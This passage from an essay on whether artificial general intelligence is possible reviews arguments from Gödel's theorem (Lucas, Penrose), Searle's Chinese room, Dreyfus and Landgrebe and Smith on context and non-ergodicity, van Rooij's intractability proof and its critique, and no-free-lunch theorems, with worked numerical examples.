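Penrose answers that the trouble arises only when the claim covers statements of every kind. He restricts his argument to statements that a particular computation will never stop. Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for example, is equivalent to the statement that a program searching for an exception will run for ever. Penrose imagines a believer who judges only statements of this type and is always right. Such a believer could trust its own judgments without contradiction.

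The difficulty with Penrose's new argument is that it applies truth and provability to statements that are themselves about truth and provability, much as the paradoxical sentence "This sentence is false" does. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, finds that the argument seems to rely on an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require further assumptions. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* proves that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. It also constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature that the paper calls pathological. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, considers Penrose's argument the most sophisticated of its kind and builds a system with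 suitable notions of truth and provability. Gödel's either/or conclusion can be proved in that system, but it is weaker than the conclusion Penrose wants.

Penrose also answers the points about error and complexity. He accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but says that the mistakes are correctable and that his argument concerns what mathematicians could establish in principle. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott was unconvinced. He pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which went unrefuted for eleven years, and complained that Penrose never makes clear when a belief counts as "unassailable."

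Penrose's more modest conclusion is that mathematicians do not rely on an algorithm that they could know to be sound, and he notes that none of his nine critics disputed it. Even if he is right, they could still rely on a sound algorithm that nobody could recognise as sound from its description, or on an imperfect one whose errors they usually catch.

Penrose regards these possibilities as far-fetched. He doubts that evolution would have produced an algorithm for advanced set theory, since it did not help early humans survive. He also argues that if engineers trained a robot to do mathematics, they would know the training procedure, even if the finished robot were too complicated to follow. They could then use the procedure to work out a formal system for everything the robot would ever firmly assert.

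This reply is relevant to today's neural networks, whose makers know how they trained them but often can't explain how the networks reach an answer. However, it doesn't fill the gap, because engineers can know how to train a network without knowing that everything it will assert is true. They could write down the Gödel sentence for their robot and still not know whether the sentence was true.

### Physics that no computer could copy

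The Gödel argument is Penrose's main reason for thinking that the brain relies on a non-computable physical process. No known theory describes such a process. Penrose expects that a future theory uniting quantum physics with the physics of large objects will, and admits to being "at a disadvantage here, since this theory has yet to be discovered!" He suggests that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

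Stanley Klein, another of the nine critics, objected that quantum effects would be hard to find in the brain because it is so warm and its proteins are so floppy. He also complained that Penrose never described a change in the connections between neurons that quantum physics could produce but ordinary physics could not. Penrose says he has other reasons for his physics, but he relies mainly on the Gödel argument. Without it, as Chalmers observes, readers have little reason to believe that physics is non-computable or that thinking depends on quantum processes.

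### Searle's room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story.

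Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. This is different from AGI, which concerns the range and level of a machine's abilities. He did not object to "weak AI," the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

To test strong AI, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. An English rulebook tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, and he identifies them only by their shapes. The people outside call the incoming symbols stories and questions, and the rulebook a program. The rules are so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers, yet he still understands no Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he argues that running the program cannot be enough for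 understanding. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

Researchers at Berkeley gave what Searle calls the systems reply. They argued that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and apply them in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. A defender can reply that the memorised program forms a separate subsystem, which understands Chinese although the man does not. Searle thinks this begs the question, because the only evidence for the subsystem's understanding is that it gives the right answers.

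Searle has a point, but his inference is also doubtful. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, so the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that nothing inside him understands it. The thought experiment does little to resolve the disagreement. People who think understanding is a matter of performing the right function will say the system understands Chinese, and those who don't will side with Searle.

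Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs, to connect its symbols to the world. Searle replies that this already concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and still understands only the rules.

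The brain-simulator reply is closest to the usual argument that AGI is possible. In this reply, the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. Searle replaces the computer with a man who operates the valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction between two neurons. The right answers come out, but Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's "causal properties," meaning its physical power to produce understanding.

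The weakness of this answer is that Searle cannot say what those properties are. He treats whether a chemistry other than the brain's could produce understanding as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. That is reasonable, but nobody can check whether a computer lacks the properties until somebody identifies them. A functionalist would say that pipes doing everything the neurons do would understand too, however strange that sounds.

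Searle accepts that machines can think. "We are precisely such machines," he writes, and an artificial copy of a nervous system could presumably think too. But he denies that anything could think *solely* because it runs the right program.

In 1950, Turing addressed a related objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had refused to accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of what it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to *be* the machine. The same would be true of other people, yet everyone politely assumes that they think. Turing proposed questioning the machine about its sonnet, as an examiner questions a student to find out whether they understand a subject or have learned it by rote. Searle replies to such arguments that he is asking what understanding is,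 not how anyone can tell whether another being understands. He thinks understanding must be more than a program and its output.

### What the arguments predict

Even if Searle is right, we can't infer from his argument how well machines will perform. His thought experiment assumes a program whose answers match a native speaker's, so how well a real computer speaks Chinese is not evidence for or against him.

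The only prediction about behaviour that Lucas's argument yields is that no consistent machine will prove its own Gödel sentence. This is correct, because it follows from Gödel's theorem. Whether people can do better is disputed, and nobody has shown that they can by writing down the Gödel sentence of a machine that matches human mathematicians and establishing that the sentence is true.

AI systems proved several major theorems in 2026, but these do not refute Lucas, who expected machines to surpass people in nearly every respect. Any theorem that a machine derives from its axioms is, by definition, one that its formal system can prove, so no list of such theorems will include the system's own Gödel sentence. A machine with stronger axioms can prove the Gödel sentence of a weaker system, but so can a person who accepts the same axioms. The logical question is whether human reasoning as a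 whole corresponds to some formal system, and more theorems from machines would not answer it.

Penrose's view is easier to test, because he made claims about how machines could behave. In *Shadows of the Mind* he wrote a dialogue between a robot mathematician and its maker, and in 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could achieve that kind of "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue." Language models now hold such conversations every day, so on any ordinary reading he was wrong.

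He also wrote that a computer without genuine understanding would, at least in most cases, "eventually be found out" if questioned sensitively enough. This claim is harder to test because he didn't say how long the questioning might take.

The machine proofs also count against Penrose's broader expectations. He set out to disprove the premise that computational AI could lead to an intelligent robot that does mathematics. He also argued that if a computer had a stored list of correct answers, those answers would come from the understanding of whoever compiled the list. That doesn't explain how a computer could prove a theorem that no human had managed to prove. Penrose could still say that human understanding reaches further in principle, but to show a practical limit on machines he would need to name a result that people can reach and computers can't, and Gödel's theorem doesn't supply one.

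Writers still use both arguments against present-day AI. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) uses them, among many others, to argue that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. But Lucas, Penrose and Searle were writing about every possible program, so if they were right, switching from neural networks to another kind of software would not help. A case against neural networks in particular has to be based on how they work and learn.

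## Is human skill too dependent on context to be modelled?

People handle most of daily life without consciously working anything out. They know how close to stand to a stranger, which noise from the kitchen needs attention, and when a joke would be a mistake. The right response depends on the situation, and several critics of AI have argued that no computer could take account of situations as people do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this argument in the 1960s against programs built from hand-written rules. Later critics have made it more mathematical and applied it to machines that learn from examples.

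### What early AI took for granted

In the 1950s and 1960s many AI researchers tried to write down the knowledge that a task required, as facts and rules for combining them. The computer then searched through the combinations. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this approach worked on well-defined problems, such as proofs in simple logic, but could not cope with the loosely defined problems of ordinary life. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the researchers' confidence to four assumptions:

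1. The brain works in separate steps, with neurons acting as on/off switches.
2. The mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
3. Logical formulas can express everything that people understand.
4. The world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation, at least as far as intelligent behaviour is concerned.

The assumption about the brain was already doubtful. Neurons fire in all-or-nothing pulses, but the evidence suggested that the rate of firing carries information, and a rate can vary continuously. A digital computer can still calculate what a continuous system will do, which weakens the objection. In 1965 Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information. But he denied that anyone could simulate a brain in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would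 take too long. He mainly attacked the other three assumptions.

### Following rules and knowing how

Dreyfus argued that rules can describe a skill even if the skilled person isn't following them. He compared this to a planet, which moves as differential equations describe without solving them. Similarly, a physicist could write equations for how a cyclist stays upright, although most cyclists don't know them and have no reason to think they apply them unconsciously.

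He also argued that rules can't fully explain skill. Someone who applies a rule has to judge whether it fits the case. If another rule guides that judgement, a further rule has to guide its use, and so on without end. At some point the person must act without consulting a rule. This is a good objection to a theory of human psychology, but it doesn't show that a computer can't match human skill, because a computer carries out its lowest-level instructions automatically.

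Hubert Dreyfus later developed the alternative with his brother Stuart, an engineer. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they define know-how as "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases." A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may learn what typical ones look like and how to handle them without ever acquiring a theory of everyday physics, and there may be no such theory for a programmer to write down. If so, researchers who tried to give computers common sense by cataloguing facts were looking for something that didn't exist.

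### Deciding what matters

Betting on a horse race shows why the catalogue was so hard to write. A program can compare the horses' ages, jockeys and past results, and Dreyfus accepted that it might do better than an average tipster. But the result could depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether its jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program could never finish checking every possible factor, and if it ignored most of them, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. Dreyfus thought that human bettors keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness without examining each one.

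The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had found a similar problem in translation. In his example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out. Marvin Minsky of MIT suggested giving the program facts about the sizes of things. Dreyfus replied that a character in a James Bond film might whisper the same sentence and mean the writing pen. The listener has to recognise the kind of situation before knowing what the facts about size imply.

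A situation is also more than an arrangement of physical objects. Somebody in the back garden is at home, but somebody inside a newly bought house whose furniture hasn't arrived may not be. To recognise a situation, a program would have to notice relevant features, such as what people are wearing, and ignore others, such as how many insects are in the room. But which features are relevant depends on a wider situation, which the program would have to recognise too. The widest situation is the human way of life, which Dreyfus thought people never have to identify from the outside because they are already living it.

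This is why Dreyfus thought intelligence needed a body and a culture. People's bodily needs make some things stand out as important, and culture reshapes those needs. The needs are also vague until something satisfies them. A man who falls in love, for example, comes to need a particular woman he did not need before. Dreyfus contrasted this with a computer's table of goals, which a programmer must specify in advance, and concluded that a machine whose states are always definite could not simulate human needs.

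That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's concession that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. If it could also simulate the rest of the body and its surroundings, the simulation would include whatever physical processes produce the needs. He also saw no reason in principle why engineers couldn't build an artificial person from parts sufficiently like a human's. His argument is therefore much stronger against the programs of his day than against every possible machine.

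Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think that none existed. The complaint has held up well. Language models now routinely tell a playpen from a writing pen, and they can change their reading if the story is about spies. This refutes Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could tell the two apart. But the models learned to do this from enormous amounts of text, without being given a list of the relevant facts, which supports Dreyfus's doubts about rules written by hand.

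### What carries over to machines that learn

In 1972 Dreyfus briefly considered machines that learn. A programmer might give a machine something like a baby's reflexes, such as a response to smiles, and let it learn the rest. He thought this might solve the problem of context, but noted that nobody in AI was trying it. He also thought nobody could explain how a child gets from fixed reactions to flexible ones.

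By the late 1980s many researchers were training neural networks, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted that these did not depend on the old assumptions. A network can do a task without containing a theory of it. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had trained a network on family relationships. A few of its units roughly matched features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most matched nothing a person would recognise.

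The brothers expected the problem of relevance to come back when a network had to generalise. A network that has seen three examples of doubling may have learned a different rule that fits them equally well. People would call its next answer wrong because they share a sense of which rules are reasonable, and the examples don't contain that sense. Designers can restrict a network to the rules they consider reasonable, but then they are supplying the common sense themselves, and the network may fail in a context they didn't foresee. The brothers suggested that a network might need the brain's size and structure, human needs and emotions, and a humanlike body to generalise as people do.

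Language models are evidence against the strongest form of this suggestion. They have no hunger, childhood or limbs, yet they usually pick out what matters in a conversation. A likely explanation is that human writing reflects the concerns of people with bodies and cultures, so a model can learn many of those concerns from text.

A machine can learn a skill second-hand only if people have left a record of it, and few people have ever described exactly how hard to grip a wet glass. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this kind of practical intelligence underlies the rest of thought and that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. The second claim is too strong, because a robot that handles glasses can record what its sensors detect and learn from its mistakes. But text alone won't supply this experience. That limitation matters a great deal if AGI has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen,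 and much less if it only has to do office work.

### Uses that nobody can list

In 2022 Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman returned to the problem of lists in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They argued from affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with certain goals and abilities. One of their examples is an engine block, which normally helps to power a car but could also serve as a tractor's chassis, hold down papers or crack open coconuts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

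1. The uses of an object depend on the user's goals, abilities and surroundings as well as on the object.
2. These can vary without limit, so the number of uses is indefinite.
3. The uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't reveal that its corner will crack a coconut.
4. Therefore nobody can list the uses in advance or write a rule that generates them all.
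5. An algorithm can only work with possibilities that its starting definitions already allow.
6. Therefore no algorithm can discover genuinely new uses, although organisms do so regularly.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the lack of a list, because a short procedure can cover cases that nobody has listed. For example, repeated division finds the largest common divisor even of numbers that nobody has written down. Dreyfus made a similar point against Bar-Hillel in 1972, when he wrote that a machine need not store infinitely many facts because it can derive new ones from those it has.

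Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman try to answer this reply with step 3. But a robot could find a new use without deducing it from another, by predicting what would happen if it struck a coconut against a hard corner, or by trying it. Its predictions would sometimes be wrong, and it would certainly miss some uses, but the same is true of people. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would need to show that people can find useful possibilities that no such process of prediction and trial could reach.

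Step 5 is more persuasive for some programs than for others. If a program describes an engine block only by its weight and price, it can't discover that the corners are sharp. A network that learns from camera images isn't restricted to a short list of properties, though its sensors still limit what it can discover, much as eyes and ears limit people.

The three also argue that an organism has its own goals because it has to keep itself alive, whereas a machine gets its goals from its makers. This is close to Dreyfus's argument about needs. It may be true of present machines, but we can infer little from it about their abilities. An employee, for example, may find new ways of reaching goals that somebody else has set.

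### A gamble that grows and shrinks

Landgrebe and Smith make a broader claim about learning from experience in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, revised 2025) and again in their paper of October 2026. They distinguish complex systems from systems that explicit equations can describe. In a complex system, the parts affect one another, energy keeps the system out of equilibrium, and behaviour depends on context. The system's range of possible states can also change as it evolves. All organisms are complex in this sense, and they argue that such systems are non-ergodic.

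A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means

lim(T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average over time in a single history. The right side, E[X], is the average across all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. Rolling a fair die is a simple example in discrete time. One person who rolls it thousands of times will average about 3.5, and so will thousands of people who roll it once each. Now suppose each person first picks one of two trick dice at random and has to keep it. One die has a 1 on every face and the other has a 6. The average across people is still about 3.5, but each person rolls only 1s or only 6s, so the process is non-ergodic.

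Landgrebe and Smith borrow a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05,

so the average wealth across all players grows by 5 percent a round. But over many rounds a player will win about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical multiplier for a single round is therefore

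√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

which is a loss of about 5 percent.

Starting with $100, a player has four equally likely results after two rounds: $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but three of the four are below $100. After 100 rounds the average has grown to about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average.

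### From the gamble to machine learning

During training, a learning program typically adjusts itself to reduce its average error on n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here f is the function the program has learned, and ℓ measures how far its answer f(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ. The usual guarantees that a low error will carry over to new cases assume that those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition. They argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so a machine will always face situations that its training distribution did not contain. If so, a low error in training would not guarantee a low error in future cases.

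Their own gamble shows a gap in this reasoning, because a process can be non-ergodic even though its rules never change and a simple model describes it well. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the multiplier has the same two values, with the same probabilities, in every round. A learner that watched a thousand rounds could estimate those probabilities and predict both the growing average and the shrinking typical fortune. The logarithm of the multiplier is ergodic, with an average of about −0.053 both across players and over a long series of rounds.

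Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble doesn't represent real complex systems, which they think lack its regularity. But then their argument depends on real systems lacking that regularity, which non-ergodicity doesn't establish. Human behaviour clearly has some recurring patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models capture enough of them to produce mostly correct syntax.

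A change of distribution doesn't guarantee failure either. Suppose a program that reads handwritten digits misreads 30 percent of barred sevens and 1 percent of everything else. If barred sevens make up 1 percent of the digits in training, the program's error rate is about 1.3 percent. If they make up 10 percent of the digits it reads in use, the rate triples to 3.9 percent, but the program still reads about 96 digits in 100 correctly.

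More generally, suppose no kind of case is more than k times as common in use as in training, and the program handles each kind as well as before. Then its error rate can rise at most k-fold. This limit does not apply to cases that were absent from training, which are the ones that worry Landgrebe and Smith. A program may still get such cases right. For example, one that has learned to double numbers from three small examples will also give the right answer for a million.

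### Acting on a partial model

People also have to handle conversations and emergencies after experiencing only a limited range of them. Landgrebe and Smith think the brain can cope with this, but that a machine would need an adequate mathematical model, which nobody can obtain. Their argument therefore depends heavily on what "adequate" means.

Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith treat it as meaning perfect. In discussing self-driving cars, for example, they ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and Rapaport thinks a better test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents overall. Landgrebe and Smith also warn that a machine might answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. That would be a serious failure, but people under pressure sometimes respond badly too.

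A model that included everything might even be useless. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that models have to leave things out because anyone who took in every detail would be too overwhelmed to act. Animals' senses also ignore most of their surroundings. This explains why a machine doesn't need a complete model of the world, but not how it should choose what to leave out, which was Dreyfus's question.

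Rapaport also points out that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a limit of current mathematics. They accept that mathematicians will invent new kinds of model, but say that modelling complex systems would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport answers that this is an appeal to authority, and that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He adds that engineers build steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith count as complex systems.

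These replies defeat the claim of impossibility, but they don't show that a partial model will be good enough for AGI. Rapaport himself doubted that statistical learning alone could achieve AGI, and favoured combining it with explicitly programmed common sense. Language is an important test of whether partial models perform well enough. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and claim that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Language models now respond appropriately throughout many ordinary conversations. They still make mistakes, so Landgrebe and Smith can deny that this is mastery, but collecting useful data has proved possible.

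The argument from context therefore gives no good reason to think that AGI is impossible in principle, and it falls well short of showing that AGI is infeasible. It does give a good reason to test a machine in unfamiliar conditions before relying on it there. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that keep changing, and evidence can settle whether they are right. How much such failures would matter depends on the job, since a machine that sorts letters meets far fewer new situations than a nurse does.

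## Do theorems about learning rule out AGI?

In 2024 van Rooij and colleagues announced a proof that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable. If they are right, AGI might still be possible in principle, but the main method of building it would fail.

### An engineer with perfect data

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in far better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can collect examples of human behaviour at will, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details. Ingenia can use any training method, including methods nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists.

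Van Rooij and colleagues write situations and behaviours as strings of 0s and 1s. A situation is n digits long, so n measures how complicated situations can get. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. The margin can shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The paper calls this problem AI-by-Learning.

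This is a very low bar. If two of eight possible behaviours would be human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 25 percent of the time. If situations are 100 digits long and the margin is 1/n², Ingenia's program passes with a success rate of 25.01 percent. The training method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success, like the margin, doesn't shrink too fast as situations get longer. Van Rooij and colleagues' "Ingenia Theorem" is that AI-by-Learning is intractable even under these lenient conditions. They argue that real engineers, who have messy data and higher ambitions, must face a problem at least as hard.

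### Telling a perfect rule from a coin toss

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples that each pair a string of n digits with a single 0 or 1, and it guarantees that one of two things is true:

- Some fast program, at most k digits long, predicts the final 0 or 1 correctly every time.
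- No program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

The task is to say which is true. The two cases are very different, and in principle it doesn't take many examples to tell them apart. If k is 1,000, about 6,700 random examples are enough to expose, with 99 percent confidence, every program of that length that is wrong more than a tenth of the time. But there are more than 10³⁰⁰ programs to check, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give us fast methods for a huge range of other problems that have no known fast solution. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

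The reduction runs as follows:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give the method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the final digits as behaviours, with k as the size limit.
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will very probably produce a program that beats chance. If no program can beat chance, they will all fail the test.
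5. The test therefore reveals which case is true, and the whole procedure is fast. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

The bar can be so low because the method can be run many times. A method that works on only one run in 100 has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 runs.

The logic is sound if Ingenia's method has to work on any examples it receives. But step 2 gives it examples that have nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition."

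### Any behaviour, or human behaviour?

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof changes the problem at this step. Learning human behaviour only requires a method to succeed on one distribution, that of people's actual behaviour, but solving Perfect-vs-Chance requires it to succeed on every distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples.

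Computer scientists have long known that some of those distributions defeat every practical learner. For example, suppose the correct response to each string is one digit of its encrypted version. A computer with the secret key can produce examples easily, but if the encryption is good, a learner without the key finds no usable pattern in any reasonable time. Human behaviour has much more structure. People's sentences mostly follow a grammar, and their chess moves follow the rules. Nobody has shown that learning from human behaviour is as hard as breaking a code.

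The proof uses no facts about people, so it would apply equally well to other subjects, as Guerzhoy points out. One of his examples is sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. If the proof showed that learning human behaviour is intractable, it would also show that learning to sort these images is intractable. But learning to sort them is certainly tractable, since the rule is just to average the pixels and compare the result with 128. He makes the same point about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which a neural network learned to classify well in 2012.

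The underlying mistake is to confuse the worst case with the actual case. A proof of intractability normally shows that no fast method solves *every* instance of a problem, and many instances may still be easy. Guerzhoy compares this to checking whether a list of conditions can all be true together. For example, a host might have the conditions "Ann or Bob comes" and "Bob stays away or Carl comes." Checking such lists is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method when each condition mentions only two people, as these do, because ruling out one option forces the other. If Ann stays away, Bob has to come, and then Carl does too. The host can follow such chains until everything fits or a contradiction appears.

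The same confusion affects the claim that real engineers face a harder problem than Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues gave Ingenia perfect data and a low bar for success, which makes the problem easier. But they also required a method that works on any efficiently sampled distribution, which may make the problem much harder than learning from people. The theorem therefore sets no minimum difficulty for the real task.

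According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. This excludes some distributions, but the remaining class includes human behaviour if human thought is a manageable kind of computation. The class also includes the brightness of images, so belonging to it doesn't indicate how hard a distribution is to learn.

A better defence of the proof might be that people can follow almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, including an encryption algorithm, so some parts of human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the examples include people's written working. If the examples leave out a secret key, a machine will fail to predict the encrypted message, but so will anyone else without the key. For this defence to work, someone would have to find an unlearnable part of human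 behaviour that matters for AGI.

In 2026 van Rooij and Guest repeated the intractability claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article for psychologists. They wrote that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The main text does not address Guerzhoy's objection, and without an answer to it the prediction has no mathematical support.

Existing systems are also evidence against the way van Rooij and colleagues apply their theorem. They call current AI systems "decoys" that "fail to meet the low standard" of doing slightly better than chance, and they extend this claim to single capacities such as language. But language models do far better than chance. A model chooses each piece of text from tens of thousands of options, nearly all of which would be nonsense, and it usually chooses something a person might write, even after thousands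 of words of context.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that written text is only a small part of human behaviour, and that their theorem concerns what happens as situations become ever more complicated. But the theorem doesn't establish how complicated situations must be before learning becomes hopeless, so everyday human life might lie beyond that point or well short of it.

Guerzhoy acknowledges that none of this proves human behaviour is learnable. A proof either way would need a precise mathematical description of the distribution, which nobody has. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable.

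### Why no learner wins everywhere

The *no-free-lunch theorems* describe another limit, which applies even to a learner with unlimited time. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version in 1997 for programs that search for the best solution to a problem. The version for learning is easy to check in a small case.

Suppose a shop is either open or closed on each of three days, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible schedules. A learner sees what happens on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday. One learner predicts that Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday, and another predicts the opposite.

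| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | open | right | wrong |
| open | open | closed | wrong | right |
| open | closed | open | wrong | right |
| open | closed | closed | right | wrong |
| closed | open | open | right | wrong |
| closed | open | closed | wrong | right |
| closed | closed | open | wrong | right |
| closed | closed | closed | right | wrong |

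Each learner is right under four of the eight rules, and no cleverer learner could do better. Whatever happens on Monday and Tuesday, exactly two rules still fit, and they disagree about Wednesday. Any prediction is therefore right under one of them and wrong under the other. For every learner A,

(1/8) Σ_f [A predicts f(Wednesday) correctly] = 1/2,

where the sum runs over the eight rules f, and the bracket counts as 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't. The same reasoning works for any number of cases. If all yes/no rules count equally, every learner averages 50 percent on the cases it hasn't seen.

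*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) concludes that no learning is general independent of the tasks to be learned. This is correct if "general" means able to learn every possible rule. But the theorem depends on giving every rule equal weight, and in the world some rules are more likely than others. Shops, for example, tend to keep regular hours. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the shop is always open, a 30 percent chance that it is always closed, and a 40 percent chance split equally among the other six rules. The learner that copies Tuesday is then right about 73 percent of the time, and its rival about 27 percent.

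The copying learner does well because its built-in preference, or inductive bias, suits the way shops behave. Guerzhoy gives convolutional neural networks as a real example. These networks detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, which suits photographs because an eye or a wheel looks much the same wherever it appears. He adds that researchers may never find an equally good bias for learning human behaviour in general, but nobody has proved that none exists.

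Most possible rules are also of no use to anyone. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white pictures. A yes/no rule assigns an answer to each picture, so there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ rules. Nearly all of them are patternless lists of answers, with no description much shorter than the list itself. These rules bring every learner's average accuracy down to 50 percent. People can't learn them either, so a machine could have human breadth without learning any of them.

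### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that even people have general intelligence. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence," according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people are highly specialised and only imagine that they are general. At chess, for example, people can't hold enough possible lines of play in memory, so computers easily beat them.

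Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed this view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution adapted people to survive in the physical world, and that people overlook the tasks they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

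Goldfeder and colleagues use no-free-lunch results to reject definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a specialist will do better. But this argument assumes that what a system learns for one task doesn't help with others. Someone who learns repeated division, for example, doesn't need a separate method for each pair of numbers. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share a structure and can hurt when they conflict. How much structure human tasks share is an empirical question that can't be settled with a no-free-lunch theorem.

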